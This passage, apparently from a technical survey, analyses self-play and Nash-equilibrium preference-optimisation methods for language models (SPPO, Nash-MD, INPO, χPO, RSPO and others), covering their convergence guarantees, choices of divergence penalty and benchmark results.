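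In the preference game, two players each choose a policy. The first player receives P(π ≻ π′), the average probability that its policy's answer beats the other's, and the second receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). A Nash equilibrium is a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. In the circular example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Answer A wins 50% of its comparisons with A, 90% with B and 10% with C, so it wins 50% on average against this policy, as do B and C. A policy that always gave A would lose to C 90% of the time.

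A population's preferences can be circular even if no individual's are. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one type of person prefers C to A, a second prefers A to B and a third prefers B to C, and each is indifferent between the other pairs. With equal numbers of each type, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If the first type makes up slightly less than a third of people, say 30%, A gets the highest reward, and RLHF without a penalty always answers A. If it makes up slightly more than a third, RLHF always answers C. In both cases, the equilibrium still gives each answer a probability close to a third.

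### SPPO: win rates as rewards

SPPO, the method in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, uses an answer's win rate against the current policy as its reward. An exact round gives

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z.

This is the closed form from RLHF, with the previous round's model as the reference and a penalty weight of 1/η. It is called a multiplicative-weights update because it multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with that answer's success. The table shows one step in the circular example with η = 1.

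| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Win rate against the current policy | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| New probability | 0.519 | 0.265 | 0.216 |

A's win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54. C does best because it usually beats A, the most common answer. A also gains, although it is already more common than at the equilibrium, because it meets B more often than C.

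The training code cannot compute Z for a language model. A policy's average win rate against itself is always one half, so log Z is close to η/2 when η is small. (In the example it is 0.503.) SPPO substitutes η/2 and minimises

(log [π(y)/π_t(y)] − η [P(y ≻ π_t) − ½])².

Each answer's log-ratio therefore has its own target. With η = 1, the targets are 0.04 for A, −0.12 for B and 0.08 for C. Because the targets are separate, the SPPO loss discourages lowering the winner's probability, unlike the DPO and IPO losses.

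When the judge simply picks a winner from a pair, SPPO's loss is proportional to (L/η − ½)² + (L′/η + ½)², where L and L′ are the winner's and loser's log-ratios. Apart from an extra term, SPIF, which Li and colleagues derived from imitation learning, has the same loss at their settings of c = 2 and β = 0.001 if η is 1,000 and the human answer is the winner.

In the SPPO experiments, the current model wrote five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them with one another. An answer's average score against all five, including itself, was its estimated win rate. Each of the three rounds used about 20,000 new prompts, and the model was trained only on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each. Estimating win rates from only those two answers worked almost as well, with a final length-controlled win rate of 28.3%, compared with 28.5%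 when all five were used.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The DPO and IPO runs followed the same procedure with a different loss.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B, iterated DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Mistral-7B, iterated IPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
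| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 22.9% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% |

On Mistral, iterated DPO also cut the GSM8K score from 41.9 to 32.3, while SPPO finished at 42.7. SPPO's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard peaked in the second round on Mistral but kept rising on Llama. When scored by PairRM, the third-round IPO model beat the third-round SPPO model in 55% of comparisons, although its AlpacaEval 2 score was much lower. The IPO model's answers were about 28% longer, so its lead probably came from PairRM's bias towards longer answers.

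### What SPPO's guarantee covers

Like SPIN, SPPO penalises distance from the previous round's model only. Its convergence theorem applies to the average of the policies from all rounds. After T rounds, this average is within order 1/√T of equilibrium if every round is solved exactly and η is of order 1/√T. To use that average, a developer would have to store every round's model and pick one at random for each prompt.

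The experiments used the last model and set η to 1,000. With that η, an answer that wins 90% of its comparisons has a target log-ratio of 400 nats, which is often impossible to reach because no answer's probability can exceed one. The convergence proof also guarantees almost nothing. Even after unlimited rounds, its lower bound on the average policy's win rate against its strongest opponent cannot exceed (1 − e^(−η))/(2η), which is 48% for η = 0.1 but 0.05% for η = 1,000. As with SPIN, much of the regularisation must come from the low learning rate and early stopping.

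The guarantee has to be restricted to the average policy because the last policy can fail to approach the equilibrium. In the circular example, let E be the equal mixture and KL(E || π_t) the distance from equilibrium. Because E wins exactly half the time against any policy, one round changes this distance by log Z − η/2. The policy's average win rate against itself is one half, so log Z is at least η/2 by Jensen's inequality. The last policy therefore never gets closer to the equilibrium, however small η is. In the worked step, the distance grows from 0.070 to 0.073. The policy favours A for a while, then C, then B, and spirals slowly outwards while its average stays near E.

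### A base-model penalty for both players

Munos and colleagues add a penalty towards the base model for each player. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π || π_base) + τ KL(π′ || π_base).

Here τ is the weight of the base-model penalty. Each player's payoff falls when that player moves away from the base model and rises when the opponent does so.

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The original game can have many. If a judge rates two answers as equally good and better than everything else, for example, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. The penalty selects the mixture that keeps them in the base model's proportions. The equilibrium of the penalised game satisfies

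π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ),

which is the RLHF solution with the win rate against π* itself as the reward.

The penalty also changes the solution. The next table shows the equilibrium of the circular game for a base model with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| τ | A | B | C | Win rate of an opponent that always answers C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.1% | 26.8% | 22.1% | 59.7% |
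| 0.1 | 38.8% | 26.7% | 34.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.01 | 33.7% | 32.6% | 33.7% | 50.5% |

With τ = 1, the equilibrium is easier to beat than the base model, which loses to C 58% of the time. A penalised equilibrium guarantees a win rate of at least half only after counting both players' penalties, so an opponent further from the base model can beat it more than half the time. But the penalty also makes it possible for the last policy to converge, so developers don't need to store earlier ones.

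### Nash-MD: an opponent closer to the base model

In Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' algorithm, the policy plays against a geometric mixture of itself and the base model. Each round first forms

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_base(y)^(ητ),

and then updates the policy to

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)).

The mixture is both the opponent and the reference for the KL penalty. It is the same kind of mixture that α-SPIN uses as its reference, with α = 1 − ητ.

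The theorem says that each round multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy by at most 1 − ητ, then adds at most 2η². With a constant η, the guarantee therefore stops improving at 2η/τ. If η shrinks suitably over time, the divergence after T rounds is at most

8/[τ²(T + 1)].

For τ = 0.1 this bound is 800/(T + 1), so guaranteeing a divergence of 0.1 nats takes about 8,000 rounds. The proof assumes that the policy is a table of probabilities that can be set exactly and that the win rates are exact.

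For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with policy gradients and choose the opponent's mixture weight separately from τ. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* points out that their implementation only approximates sampling from the mixture, because it samples one token at a time.

They tested the method on summarisation, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The table shows how often each model beat one trained by ordinary self-play, where the base model's share of the mixture is zero.

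| Base model's share of the opponent mixture | Win rate against ordinary self-play |
| --- | --- |
| 0.125 | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% |
| 1 | 21.1% |

A small share seems to help and a large one clearly hurts, but the results between 0.125 and 0.5 are uneven, so differences of a few points are probably noise. The best model also beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that they used different learned preference models for the two methods and did not tune each method's training settings. They present the experiment as showing that their method can run on a language model, not as evidence that it is better than RLHF.

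### INPO: two penalties without a mixed opponent

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid sampling from the mixture. Their method, INPO, keeps it as the reference but uses the current policy as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_base(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

They write 1/η where this formula has η. As in α-SPIN, the mixed reference amounts to two penalties, one for moving away from the previous model and one for moving away from the base model.

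INPO doesn't need to estimate win rates. The current policy writes two answers, the judge picks a winner, and the loss is

(gap − η/2)²,

where the gap is the winner's log-ratio to the mixture minus the loser's. This is IPO's loss with a different reference. The judge's verdict on a single pair is a poor guide to either answer's overall win rate, but the errors cancel if both answers come from the current policy.

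In the circular example, the average verdicts on the three pairs set targets of a 0.4η gain for A on B, B on C, and C on A. No policy can meet all three targets, so minimising the loss produces a compromise that gives more weight to common pairs. When A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A gains 0.16η on B and C gains 0.04η on A. These gains equal η times the differences between the answers' win rates, which are 0.54 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.58 for C. If all three pairs were equally common, no answer would gain on any other.

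INPO's last policy also converges to the penalised equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues assume that the log-ratio of policy to base model never exceeds B for any answer. With the same shrinking η as Nash-MD, the remaining divergence is at most 32C²/[τ²(T + 1)], where C is the larger of Bτ and 1. If B is 100 nats and τ is 0.1, C is 10 and the bound on the divergence is 320,000/(T + 1), which is 400 times the bound for Nash-MD.

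Playing against the mixture also allows larger steps. The table below uses the circular example again, with τ = 0.1 and a base model that gives each answer a third of the time. It lists the factor by which each exact round multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium, using a linear approximation. A factor above one means that the policy moves away from equilibrium.

| η | SPPO | INPO | Nash-MD |
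| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 1.26 | 0.76 |

INPO and Nash-MD behave almost identically with small steps, but at η = 5 only Nash-MD converges. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves last-policy convergence for another update in this family, again provided the step size is chosen carefully.

Zhang and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three rounds, with a preference model as the judge.

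| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterated DPO | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO without the base-model penalty | 41.6% | 36.5% |
| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8% |

The base-model penalty explains little of INPO's large lead over SPPO. Removing the penalty lowered INPO's score by about one point on each benchmark, and INPO still scored almost nine points above SPPO on AlpacaEval 2. The rest of the lead must come from the loss, the choice of pairs or the training settings. Removing the penalty also lowered scores when a Bradley-Terry reward model was the judge, by 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.1 on Arena-Hard.

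With that reward model, full INPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, five points lower than with the preference model. The gap favours pairwise judges, but it isn't evidence of cyclic preferences, because the preference model may simply have been more accurate.

The experiments also departed from the theory in how they chose pairs. The model wrote eight answers per prompt, and a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons picked the best and the worst. Training on these two answers gives a clearer signal, but they are not random draws from the current policy, so the argument for using single verdicts no longer strictly applies.

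### Faster and more stable methods

A different way to stop the spiral is to anticipate the opponent's next move. Optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) replaces SPPO's win rate with a simple forecast:

2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1}).

If an answer's win rate is falling, the forecast is lower still, so the policy starts to change direction before it overshoots. In the circular example with η = 1, this reduces small deviations by about 3% per round without a base-model penalty.

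Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that OMWU's last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, so it avoids the bias that a penalty adds. After an initial phase, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per round. They compare how many rounds different methods need to reach a duality gap of δ, where the gap is twice the best opponent's lead over 50%. SPPO's average policy needs order 1/δ² rounds. The average policy of ONPO, from *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025), needs order 1/δ, and OMWU's last policy needs order log(1/δ). For δ = 0.01, these are 10,000, 100 and about 5 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

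The constants may cancel that advantage for language models. OMWU's guaranteed rate is proportional to ε³, where ε is the smallest probability that the limiting equilibrium gives to any answer. With just 1,000 possible answers, ε³ is at most one in a billion. The theorem also requires every possible answer to have a positive probability in some equilibrium. An answer that loses to an equilibrium policy more than half the time has zero probability in every equilibrium, so a set of answers that includes gibberish will normally fail this requirement. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tabular and neural policies. They also cite an earlier proof that OMWU's last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly in some games with only two actions.

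Most earlier proofs assume that an algorithm sets each answer's probability directly, but real training changes a network's parameters, which affect many answers at once. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) address this gap by analysing online IPO, which is ordinary self-play with a base-model penalty. They prove that its last policy converges if the penalty is strong enough. With a weaker penalty, online IPO may be unstable, but they do not know whether this is a real limit or a result of how they proved it.

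Their remedy adds a second penalty that pulls the policy towards a slowly changing reference model. In the theoretical version, training almost completely solves the game with both penalties, makes the result the new second reference, and repeats. The last policy then converges without requiring the base-model penalty to exceed a minimum strength. The practical version, Nash Prox, instead updates the second reference continuously as a moving average of the policy's parameters. Even the theoretical version assumes that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy. Tiapkin and colleagues verify this for policies stored as tables of probabilities and some other well-behaved policies, but not for language models.

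They trained Gemma-3-4B against a 2-billion-parameter judge and used a separate 27-billion-parameter model for evaluation. Nash Prox beat online IPO in 56.3% of comparisons and online DPO in 53.4%, with 99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 points. Nash Prox differs from online IPO mainly in its second reference, so the result suggests that penalising recent movement helps even alongside a base-model penalty. The extra penalty also strengthens the total regularisation, which may explain part of the gain.

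Online DPO is designed for Bradley-Terry preferences, yet it beat online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons in the language-model experiment. It diverged in a synthetic game with strongly circular preferences, so such preferences probably mattered little in the language-model experiment. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD, mainly because sampling from its mixture would have taken around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

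### How far the guarantees reach

The proofs apply to many exact rounds, but the SPPO and INPO experiments ran three approximate ones. For τ = 0.1 and three rounds, even Nash-MD's bound is 200 nats, which is so loose that it barely constrains the resulting policy. Three rounds are also too few to test whether a penalty prevents circling, since in the circular example with η = 1, SPPO takes about 28 rounds to complete one turn near the equilibrium. The models did improve on benchmarks, but those gains are not evidence that any of them came close to equilibrium.

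The theoretical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) fits the differences in win rate exactly and returns a random mixture of every round's policy. In the practical version, a model such as GPT-4o rates the policy's answers alongside one of its own, and a single model is trained with DPO on the pairs with a large difference in rating. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented the practical version and state that it does not inherit the theoretical version's guarantees.

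It still raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% over three rounds, although GPT-4o was also the judge in the evaluation. In separate runs, omitting the teacher's answers, omitting pairs from earlier rounds, or keeping only pairs in which the teacher's answer won lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. Much of the gain therefore depended on choices that the convergence theory does not cover. Tsai and colleagues also ran SPPO, and their version scored below the starting model. They tuned only the learning rate, so they draw no conclusion about the method, but the result suggests that SPPO's gains are sensitive to its settings.

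Exact updates also assume that training sees every answer, but *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that sampling from the current policy can miss rare, excellent ones. Reverse KL is only one possible penalty for these games, and the paper on RSPO, a related self-play method, compares it with others.

The theorems treat the judge's preferences as correct. They guarantee convergence to a policy that no opponent beats under the judge's scoring, so if the judge overrates long answers, the equilibrium policy will favour them too. Better optimisation does not remove this bias, because it only speeds up convergence to the same equilibrium.

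## Which divergence to penalise

Reward models and judges tend to make their worst errors on answers that the reference model rarely gives, because their training data contain few such answers. Nearly all the methods so far use reverse KL to discourage the policy from giving such answers. Forward KL and the chi-squared divergence treat them very differently.

Each of the three divergences averages a function of the ratio z(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference model's answers. The ratio is 1 where the policy matches the reference.

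| Divergence | Function averaged | Largest when the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | z log z | gives probability to answers the reference finds unlikely |
| Forward KL | −log z | drops answers the reference finds likely |
| Chi-squared | ½(z − 1)² | makes some answers many times more common |

Chi-squared divergence, like reverse KL, penalises a policy more for taking up a rare answer than for dropping a common one, but the difference is much larger. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the policy that drops B has a reverse KL of 0.62 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.47. The policy that takes up the rare answer C has a reverse KL of 1.27 and a chi-squared divergence of 5.88.

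### The over-scored answer under each penalty

Each penalty leads to a different formula for the best policy. In these formulas, c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

- reverse KL: z = exp((r − c)/β)
- forward KL: z = β/(c − r)
- chi-squared: z = (r − c)/β, or zero where that is negative

The ratio grows exponentially with the reward under reverse KL, but only linearly under chi-squared. The next table applies the formulas to the three-answer example, in which C looks impressive but is wrong. The reference gives C a probability of 0.02.

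| Penalty | C at β = 1 | True reward at β = 1 | C at β = 0.25 | True reward at β = 0.25 | Best true reward at any β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.74 | −0.48 | 0.50 |
| Forward KL | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.83 | −0.74 | 0.41 |
| Chi-squared | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The same β doesn't give the three penalties equal strength, so the last column is the fairest comparison. Forward KL does worst because it penalises the policy only for taking probability away from A and B, not for producing C. Chi-squared lets the policy replace A with B while C remains fairly rare.

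Chi-squared would limit a rare answer just as strongly if its high score were deserved. If C's learned reward of 2 were correct, the policy's expected reward at β = 0.25 would be 1.13 under chi-squared and 1.73 under reverse KL. The case for chi-squared therefore depends on high scores for rare answers being wrong more often than right.

A chi-squared penalty also works better with the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues studied. In the earlier example, a policy could raise its learned reward by 10 with a KL of only 0.0003, but its chi-squared divergence would be about 50 million. A policy's average reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most σ√(2D), where D is the chi-squared divergence and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. If σ is finite, limiting D therefore caps the gain, even when the reward has a heavy tail.

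### χPO: a one-line change to DPO

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, by Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), argues that KL is too weak a penalty where preference data are sparse. If the reference model gives some answer once in a million samples, a dataset needs roughly a million samples to include it, and ten million if the answer is ten times rarer. A policy that gives the answer half the time has a KL of 6.2 nats in the first case and 7.4 in the second, so the penalty rises by only about a fifth when the data required rises tenfold. The chi-squared divergence rises from 125,000 to 1.25 million, in proportion to the data required.

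Their analysis shows that if a reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on pairs from the reference policy, its average error on answers from another policy is at most of order √((1 + D)ε²). Penalising the divergence D therefore penalises uncertainty in the learned reward.

DPO can use penalties other than reverse KL. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) introduced f-DPO, which replaces the logarithm in DPO's loss with a function derived from the chosen divergence. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* lists forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and α-divergences among the options. In the f-DPO experiments, reverse KL usually aligned models best but made their answers less diverse.

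Chi-squared alone doesn't fit this framework. It can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, as happens to A in the example at β = 0.25, and the reward can then no longer be recovered from the ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore add the chi-squared and reverse KL penalties together. The loss of their method, χPO, is

−log σ(β[z_w + log z_w] − β[z_l + log z_l]),

where z_w and z_l are the ratios for the chosen and rejected answers. DPO has only the logarithms. χPO also clips the difference inside σ to twice the largest possible reward in either direction. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, and the guarantee holds even if its weight is very small.

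Under χPO's penalty, the best policy can make an answer at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference, up to a constant factor, where R is the range of the rewards. Under reverse KL, the limit is of order exp(R/β). With R = 2 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 21 and 485 million. In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, the best policy under the combined penalty gives C a probability of 0.10 and has a true reward of 0.66.

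### What χPO guarantees

The guarantee says that, if β is tuned suitably, the trained policy's true reward falls short of any other policy π*'s by at most order √(C*/n), where n is the number of comparisons. C* is the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over answers y drawn from π*, which equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence of π* from the reference. With enough comparisons, χPO therefore achieves a true reward close to or above that of any policy the data cover well. DPO's known guarantees depend instead on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

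Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with four answers. The reference gives a safe answer, worth ½, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n). The fourth answer is also worth 0. When n is large, a dataset of n pairs has about a 14% chance of containing neither rare answer, and the reward model may then score the rare answer worth 0 highest.

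With n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, DPO gives the worthless rare answer almost every time. χPO gives it about 0.2% of the time and falls only 0.001 short of always giving the safe answer. But DPO does fairly well here with a better β, falling 0.01 short at β = 0.11. Showing that DPO can fail at every β requires a more elaborate construction. Adding an SFT term to DPO, a previously proposed remedy, does not generally give χPO's guarantee.

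The guarantee is weak for long answers. C* is at least e^KL, so a policy 10 nats from the reference has a C* of at least 22,000. The earlier example reached 10 nats with an average of 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know. χPO's theory explains why chi-squared should resist over-optimisation, but a developer can't use it to work out how much data a real model needs.

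Huang, Zhan and colleagues also consider judges whose preferences don't fit a single ranking. They prove that covering one good policy is then not enough for any method, because a policy's quality also depends on its opponents. A self-play version of χPO has a guarantee under a stronger condition on coverage. (SPIF also involves a chi-squared divergence, but uses it to compare the model with human-written answers.)

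### RSPO: adding any penalty to SPPO

SPPO penalises movement from the previous round's model only. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, add a penalty towards the base model. Their loss is

E[(log [π(y)/π_t(y)] − η [P(y ≻ π_t) − ½])²] + λ R(π, π_base),

where R can be any of the divergences and λ is its weight. Nash-MD can't easily swap its penalty in this way, because its geometric mixture comes from reverse KL.

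The main experiments follow SPPO's set-up, again with the 0.4-billion-parameter PairRM as the judge. They start from Mistral-7B-Instruct and use about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, split into three parts, one per round. Tang, Yoon and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Penalty towards the base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
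| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | None (SPPO) | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% |
| Mistral-7B | Forward and reverse KL | 23.16% | 27.91% | 35.44% |
| Mistral-7B | Reverse KL | 25.52% | 32.26% | 34.21% |
| Mistral-7B | Chi-squared | 26.70% | 28.78% | 29.97% |
| Llama-3-8B | None (SPPO) | 31.73% | 35.15% | 38.77% |
| Llama-3-8B | Reverse KL | 31.04% | 35.89% | 43.66% |
| Llama-3-8B | Forward and reverse KL | 30.89% | 34.94% | 41.84% |
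| Llama-3-8B | Forward KL (λ = 0.1) | 26.72% | 32.22% | 36.64% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None (SPPO) | 43.68% | 49.24% | 50.54% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reverse KL | 41.87% | 48.94% | 51.83% |

The best penalty for each model raised the third-round score by 6.9 points on Mistral, 4.9 on Llama and 1.3 on Gemma. All three runs were behind SPPO after the first round, so a developer who compared methods then would have rejected the penalty. By the second round, the Mistral and Llama runs had overtaken SPPO, but the Gemma run had not.

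More rounds of SPPO did not close the gap. In a nine-round replication on Mistral, the length-controlled win rate peaked at 29.17% in the third round and fell to 24.47% by the ninth. Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 1,802 to 3,402 characters, and the raw win rate ended above its first-round level. The model seems to have over-optimised for a judge that favours longer answers, although the later rounds presumably also reused prompts.

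The penalties affected answer length differently. On Llama, reverse KL made third-round answers 21% longer than SPPO's, and the stronger of two forward KL penalties made them 6% shorter. On Mistral, a stronger forward KL penalty shortened answers and lowered the raw win rate, while stronger reverse KL and chi-squared penalties lengthened answers. Tang, Yoon and colleagues combined forward and reverse KL on Mistral to get reverse KL's higher scores with less of its extra length, but the combined run's answers were still 6% longer than SPPO's.

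### How much of the gain to believe

Tang, Yoon and colleagues chose the type and weight of the penalty separately for each model, but used the default settings for the SPPO baseline. They report comparing different weights on AlpacaEval 2, which they also use for their headline results, and mention no separate tuning data. The winning scores are therefore likely to be somewhat inflated.

The results are also noisy. On Mistral, reverse KL alone scored 34.21%. Adding forward KL with a weight of 0.01 lowered the score to 32.24%, but a weight of 0.1 raised it to 35.44%. A little forward KL is unlikely to hurt if ten times as much helps, so differences of two points between runs may be chance. The first round of the SPPO replication differed from the published score by 1.6 points. Gemma's gain is smaller than that, but Mistral's and Llama's gains are probably too large to be only noise.

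Other measures show less improvement. In comparisons scored by PairRM, the best Mistral model beat SPPO's model 57% of the time, but beat a SimPO model only 50% of the time. On ArmoRM, a separate reward model, the best Mistral model scored 0.719 overall and SPPO's scored 0.716, though SPPO's scored slightly higher on honesty and helpfulness. INPO's base-model penalty, which is also a reverse KL, added only about one point on AlpacaEval 2.

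It is also unclear how the penalty could have such a large effect. Tang, Yoon and colleagues present it as an addition to SPPO with no change to SPPO's settings, so an answer that wins 90% of its comparisons still has a target log-ratio of 400 nats. If the policy's log-ratio for that answer is 10 nats relative to both the base model and the previous model, the gradient of SPPO's squared error with respect to the log-ratio has a size of 780. Their estimate of reverse KL is the average squared log-ratio, so at λ = 0.5 the penalty's gradient has a size of 10, which changes the update by little more than 1%. Unless the code scales the two terms differently, some of the gain may have another cause.

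The chi-squared result is a poor test of χPO's theory because gradient clipping removes much of the steep growth that distinguishes chi-squared from KL. To keep training stable, the code clips the gradients for chi-squared, and for the version of forward KL used in the combination, at a maximum of 10. If the limit applies to each answer's ratio, the chi-squared penalty stops growing once an answer is ten times as likely as under the base model. A tenfold increase is only 2.3 nats, or about 0.01 nats per token in a 200-token answer.

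Tang, Yoon and colleagues also trained Llama with GPM-8B, a judge about twenty times the size of PairRM, and report a "modest" improvement of 0.44 points. They don't make clear whether this is RSPO's lead over SPPO with that judge or RSPO's gain from changing judges. The first would mean that the penalty matters little with a better judge, and the second that a better judge matters little once the penalty is in place. Either would make sense if the penalty mainly limits the damage from judge errors.

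RSPO with PairRM reportedly performs about as well as SPPO with GPM-8B but uses 8.5 billion parameters in total instead of 16 billion. The reduction applies only to training, because the finished model has 8 billion parameters in both cases.

### Which penalties the convergence theorem covers

*RSPO* proves that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. The proof requires the penalty to curve at least as strongly as the negative entropy, Σ π(y) log π(y), whose second derivative with respect to each answer's probability is 1/π(y). The table below applies this requirement to each divergence.

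| Penalty | Second derivative | At least 1/π(y)? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 1/π(y) | Always |
| Forward KL | π_base(y)/π(y)² | Only where π(y) ≤ π_base(y) |
| Chi-squared | 1/π_base(y) | Only where π(y) ≥ π_base(y) |

Forward KL alone does not provide enough curvature, as Tang, Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. It curves too little for answers that the policy has made more common, which include any that the judge overrates. The mixture of forward and reverse KL has enough curvature after rescaling, because reverse KL supplies it and forward KL never reduces it.

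They also say chi-squared passes, but this seems to be a mistake. As an answer's probability π(y) approaches zero, 1/π(y) grows without limit while chi-squared's second derivative stays fixed. Adding some reverse KL, as χPO does, would fix this.

Even for the mixture, we can infer little about the trained models from the theorem. It requires η to be no larger than the penalty weight, but SPPO's η is 1,000 and the penalty weights were at most 1. Tang, Yoon and colleagues attribute forward KL's lower raw win rates to its failure to meet the curvature condition. A simpler explanation is that forward KL led to shorter answers, and the AlpacaEval judge favours long ones. This can only be part of the explanation, because on Llama forward KL also lowered the length-controlled win rate.

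### Why reverse KL might increase diversity

Tang, Yoon and colleagues measured diversity with self-BLEU, which scores how much a model's answers overlap in wording. A lower score means more variety. They generated 16 answers per prompt and compared the first 200 tokens. The table gives results for Mistral.

| Penalty | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Self-BLEU, round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (SPPO) | 0.751 | 0.758 |
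| Chi-squared | 0.745 | 0.739 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.714 |
| Reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.691 |

Researchers usually associate reverse KL with less diversity, as in the f-DPO experiments. Tang, Yoon and colleagues suggest that it can do the opposite when the base model already gives several kinds of good answer, because the penalty then pulls the policy towards all of them.

The choice of comparison is part of the explanation. f-DPO compared reverse KL with other penalties, while SPPO has no penalty for diverging from the base model. Since reverse KL keeps equally good answers in the base model's proportions, it should preserve more variety than SPPO does.

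This doesn't explain why diversity rose from round to round. Training starts from the base model, so a penalty towards it can slow the loss of variety or restore what earlier rounds lost, but it wouldn't by itself push variety above the base model's. The table has no score for the base model, so we can't tell which of these happened. Self-BLEU measures wording, and a model can vary its wording without giving different kinds of answer.

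### When reverse KL is small but forward KL is not

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a reverse KL penalty can fail to preserve the reference model's range of answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using DAPO, a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked and then fell while the training reward kept rising. They then made the best checkpoint the reference model and continued training from it with β between 0.001 and 1.

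Up to β = 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline in accuracy. At β = 1, accuracy stopped improving but did not fall. After 100 steps, stronger penalties had greatly reduced the reverse KL but reduced the forward KL much less. The policy had stopped giving many of the answers that were likely under the reference model, though it rarely gave unlikely ones.

Huang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to reverse KL, which only lightly penalises a model for dropping answers. However, their main runs used the low-noise KL estimate inside the loss, and according to Tang and Munos, differentiating that estimate gives the gradient of *forward* KL. The penalty may therefore have been pushing down forward KL, the divergence that stayed large. They found the same pattern in accuracy when they repeated the runs with the half-square estimate, which has the correct reverse KL gradient, but they did not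 report the two divergences for those runs.

Sampling is another possible explanation. The code estimated the penalty from the policy's own answers, which almost never include an answer that the policy has stopped giving. When one does appear, a forward KL estimate gives it an enormous weight, which clipping then cuts. *RSPO*'s clipped version of forward KL has the same weakness. Tang, Yoon and colleagues also tried a version that samples answers from the base model, which avoids this problem.

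ARMOR, proposed by Huang, Wu and colleagues, also samples from the reference. It adds one correct answer from the reference to each group of the policy's answers and drops the KL penalty. These two changes alone stabilised training. The full method also optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference. It raised accuracy from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME25, which was not used to choose checkpoints. Generating the extra answers added about 25% overhead to sampling.

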